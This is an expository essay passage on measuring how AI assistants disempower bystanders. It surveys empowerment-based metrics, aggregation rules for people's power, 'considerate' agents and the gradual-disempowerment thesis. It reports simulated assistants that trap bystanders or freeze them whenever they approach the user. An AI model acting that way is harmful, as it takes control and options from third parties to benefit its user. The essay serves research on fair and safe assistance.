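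The arguments for protecting the user's agency apply just as well to the neighbour, but the assistant treats the neighbour as part of the surroundings. More effort would avoid the conflict in this case, but some conflicts can't be avoided. If two people share a thermostat and the assistant always obeys one of them, the other has no say over the temperature. If it requires both to agree, neither can change the temperature alone.

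### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues study this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They use the term "bystander" for someone whom an assistant affects but doesn't serve. In one of their examples, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for other people to organise their own work.

Their measure starts from effective empowerment, the information a person's actions carry about future states. Let $J_B(\pi_A)$ be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps discounted, when the assistant follows policy $\pi_A$. The bystander's disempowerment is

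$$D_B = J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$ is the policy of a reference assistant in the same place with the same people. If $D_B$ is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

That baseline affects what counts as harm. In one simulated layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant left it there because moving it wouldn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. It wouldn't count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

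Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for disempowerment. They define a trade-off action as one that raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, compared with the reference assistant. Let $\eta$ be the discounted number of extra times the trained assistant takes such actions, and let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most the bystander can gain from everything else it does differently. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

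$$\eta\, \delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}$$

For example, four extra trade-offs that each reduce the bystander's agency by 0.5 bits outweigh any other gains totaling less than 2 bits. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it shows that the outcome depends on how often the assistant takes such actions, not on whether the surroundings allow them. The inequality doesn't include the size of the user's gain, so a small convenience for the user can come with a large loss for the bystander.

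### Four hundred small grids

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on 5-by-5 grids, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. A simulated user and bystander each walk to a goal square, earn a reward and then get a new goal. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. One version learned to maximise the user's empowerment. Another learned to help the user reach an inferred goal, although according to the paper's appendix it could observe that goal. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

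| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push a box next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull a box next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant whose side effects were as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would score about 50%. Five of the eight rates are fairly close to that. The layouts are also cramped, and the program that generated them is designed to start the user in a spot where boxes can trap them. The rates show that bystander disempowerment is easy to produce, but they are little evidence of how common it would be in a home or an office.

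The comparison between objectives is more informative because both versions of each assistant faced the same layouts. The difference was not significant for the two assistants that had to stand next to a box to move it, but was highly significant for the two that could move any box. The choice of objective therefore mattered more for the more capable assistants, though greater ability did not always make an assistant more harmful.

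The most striking result came when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. With goal inference, the rate was 96%, and in a layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. The researchers hypothesize that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and that freezing the bystander removes it.

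The other version estimated the user's empowerment by simulating three steps in which everyone else moves at random. This estimate already allowed for the bystander's movements, so the assistant had less reason to prevent them. If this explanation is right, the bystander was protected by a simplification in the estimate, not by empowerment itself. A frozen bystander can't step into the user's path, so freezing the bystander might give the user more control under an estimate that predicted movements more accurately.

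Maximising empowerment also caused a kind of harm that goal inference did not. In one layout, the assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

### Including the bystander in the objective

A simple remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. In 106 of these, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. Maximising the sum instead increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference to it in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the user significantly less.

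The user's loss isn't necessarily a fault. If the user gained because the assistant stood in someone's way, a fair assistant should give up some of that gain. But people may not want a personal assistant that gives equal weight to a stranger's interests and their own, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

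### Rules for combining people's power

A sum lets a large gain for one person make up for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham wanted to limit such trades. They start from individual power $I_h$, the logarithm of the effective number of goals that person $h$ can attain, and combine it across people as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter $\xi > 0$ sets how strongly the rule protects the least powerful. At $\xi = 1$, each term in the sum is 1 divided by one person's effective number of goals. People with few effective goals therefore contribute most to the sum, and a person with unlimited power contributes nothing.

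Suppose the user and the neighbour never make mistakes, and entering each room is a goal. At first they have two rooms each, or 1 bit, so each contributes 1/2 to the sum, which is 1, and $P$ is 0. If the assistant blocks E, the neighbour has 0 bits and contributes 1. The user's term is always above 0, so the sum exceeds 1 and $P$ is negative, however many rooms the user gains.

| What the assistant does | User's rooms | Neighbour's rooms | Plain sum of power | P with ξ = 1 |
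|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 2 | 2 | 2 bits | 0 |
| Pushes the object in front of E | 5 | 1 | 2.32 bits | −0.26 |
| Carries the object outside | 5 | 2 | 3.32 bits | 0.51 |

Both rules give the highest rank to carrying the object outside. If that is impossible, the plain sum favours blocking E whenever the user ends up with more than four rooms.

Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from axioms. Under one axiom, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one increases $P$. Under another, some losses are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. Given the remaining axioms, either of these leads to the same family of formulas. So someone who accepts the other axioms and wants only a mild preference for equality also has to accept an absolute limit on some trades. Choosing a smaller $\xi$ makes the limit start at larger losses but doesn't remove it.

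Heitzig and Potham compare the protection of a person's last binary choice to the idea of minimal individual rights, but concede that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme. It is clearly too strong when the neighbour's two rooms are nearly identical, because losing one hardly matters and the formula still forbids the trade. The protection also isn't limited to people with few options. If two people have 1,000 goals each, halving one person's goals adds as much to the sum as removing the other's term would subtract, so no gain to the other can make up for it, even though somebody with 500 goals left hasn't lost a minimal right.

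In other cases, the protection is too weak. Suppose three people have two rooms each. Taking one room from one of them and giving the others three more each changes the sum from 1.5 to 1.4, so $P$ rises. With a million others, each would need to gain only about two millionths of a goal to outweigh one person's loss of their last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains to $k$ other people who also start with 1 bit each if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would require a $\xi$ of about 33. But then no gain to one equally powerful person could make up for even a fall from 2 effective goals to 1.96.

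A separate minimum level of power for each person would express a right more directly. But somebody would have to choose the minimum, and an assistant might still be unable to keep everyone above it in some situations.

The formula also favours sharing resources equally, provided that extra resources don't become much more useful in large amounts. If two patients each need ten doses of a medicine and only ten are available, giving them five each might help neither. The formula could then favour giving all ten to one patient, because this increases that patient's power and leaves the other with no less power than five doses would have given them.

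### Agents that consider others

Power counts what people could attain, but an assistant can also consider how well they are likely to do. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent extra reward at the end of its task for the future prospects of others. If its last action takes it from state $s$ to state $s'$, its reward for that step is

$$\alpha_1 r_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

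Here $r_1$ is the agent's ordinary reward, and each $V$ gives the discounted reward that someone could expect from a state. The agent needs a probability $P(V)$ for each $V$ but doesn't have to know how many people there are. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight its own task and other people's prospects, respectively. Unlike attainable utility preservation, this method measures what others can expect, and it can allow for their mistakes because $V$ need not be based on the best policy.

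Alamdari and colleagues tested a version for agents that act at the same time. Two agents each had to make a box, and doing so required the only key to a factory. The scores below are negative because each step subtracts 1, and an agent that can't finish scores much lower.

| Weight on the other agent | Considerate agent | Other agent | What the considerate agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
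| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent go first |

Returning the key leaves the considerate agent worse off by 1 and the other better off by 90, so a weight just above 1/90 on the other's outcome is enough for the agent to return it. Much of the harm an assistant does to bystanders may be similar, in that a little attention would prevent it at almost no loss to the user. Above a weight of 1, the agents only exchange places and the total doesn't improve. This is closer to a real conflict of interest, and concern for others doesn't settle who should go first.

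The agent can replace the average with the worst prospect among the possible functions $V$, or it can count only losses compared with the start. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. The agent favours a place near most of the others if it uses the average, and a place that shortens the longest walk if it uses the worst case. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would make things worse for one of the others.

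Caring more about one person can also harm another. In a second example, three agents are walking to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to one of them. An agent that gives the owner no weight tramples the flowers. With a weight of 1, it walks around them. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path.

The caring coefficients therefore raise the same question about priorities as the joint objective did. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's rewards may be on very different scales, and say they haven't explained where a realistic set of functions $V$ would come from. Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem of differing scales by counting goals.

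*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari et al., 2024) also describes a version of the measure based on the skills or tasks that others can still start. In its example, a robot chef works in a shared student kitchen. If another student is equally likely to want any of ten recipes and three need milk, a robot that uses the last of the milk loses 30% of this part of its reward. The simplest form of the measure counts a recipe as available if the student can begin it, even if they usually burn the dish.

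### Gradual disempowerment

In a kitchen or a hall, we can usually tell which assistant caused a loss. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of human influence that no single system has to cause. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI systems replaced most of that labour, companies and governments would have less reason to serve people's needs. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for instance, would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were politically represented.

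Competition could drive this process even if nobody wanted the result, because a company that insisted on close human oversight might lose business to one that didn't. Losses in one area could also make losses in others harder to resist. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that arises from many agents rather than a single agent or event.

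A measure built for one user can miss such a process. Suppose 1,000 people each have an assistant that increases its user's power by 0.1 bits and reduces everyone else's by 0.0002 bits. Each person gains 0.1 bits from their own assistant and loses about 0.2 from the other 999, so everyone ends up about 0.1 bits worse off. But anyone who gave up their assistant alone would lose another 0.1 bits, so nobody has a reason to do it, and every assistant passes a test of whether it helps its own user. A measure that covered all 1,000 people would detect the problem, but only if the assistant could predict very small effects on each of them.

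Measures of absolute power can also miss a loss of relative power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may stay rich but lose their share of influence over the economy. Heitzig and Potham's $P$ depends only on the power of humans, so it can rise while AI systems gain power much faster. They note that their own system could cause this, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand, and say it is debatable whether that would be a problem if people's power also grew. It would become a problem if AI systems later used their greater share of power to reduce what people can do.

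Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario relies too heavily on technology as the force that drives social change. He says the scenario includes feedback that makes disempowerment worse, but not feedback that would slow or reverse it. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it, so the future could take several paths, not just a steady decline. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

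This is a good reason to doubt that the process is inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it, and they answer "not necessarily", because those who gain economic power could use it to weaken resistance. The door image also understates competition, since a company that stays outside may go bankrupt. Jedlička shows that the argument leaves out important social forces, but doesn't show that they would be strong enough to stop the process.

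Whether people could resist depends partly on what they can do together, which measures of individual power capture poorly. Heitzig and Potham calculate one person's chances by averaging over the goals that everyone else might have. Suppose a strike works only if all 100 workers join, and each would join under half of their possible goals. If those goals are independent, a worker who wants to strike has a 1 in $2^{99}$ chance of success. The ability to strike then adds almost nothing to anyone's measured power, so that measure would barely fall if automation removed the ability. Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that one could also measure a group's power by the goals its members can attain together. That measure would reflect the loss for workers who share the goal of a strike.
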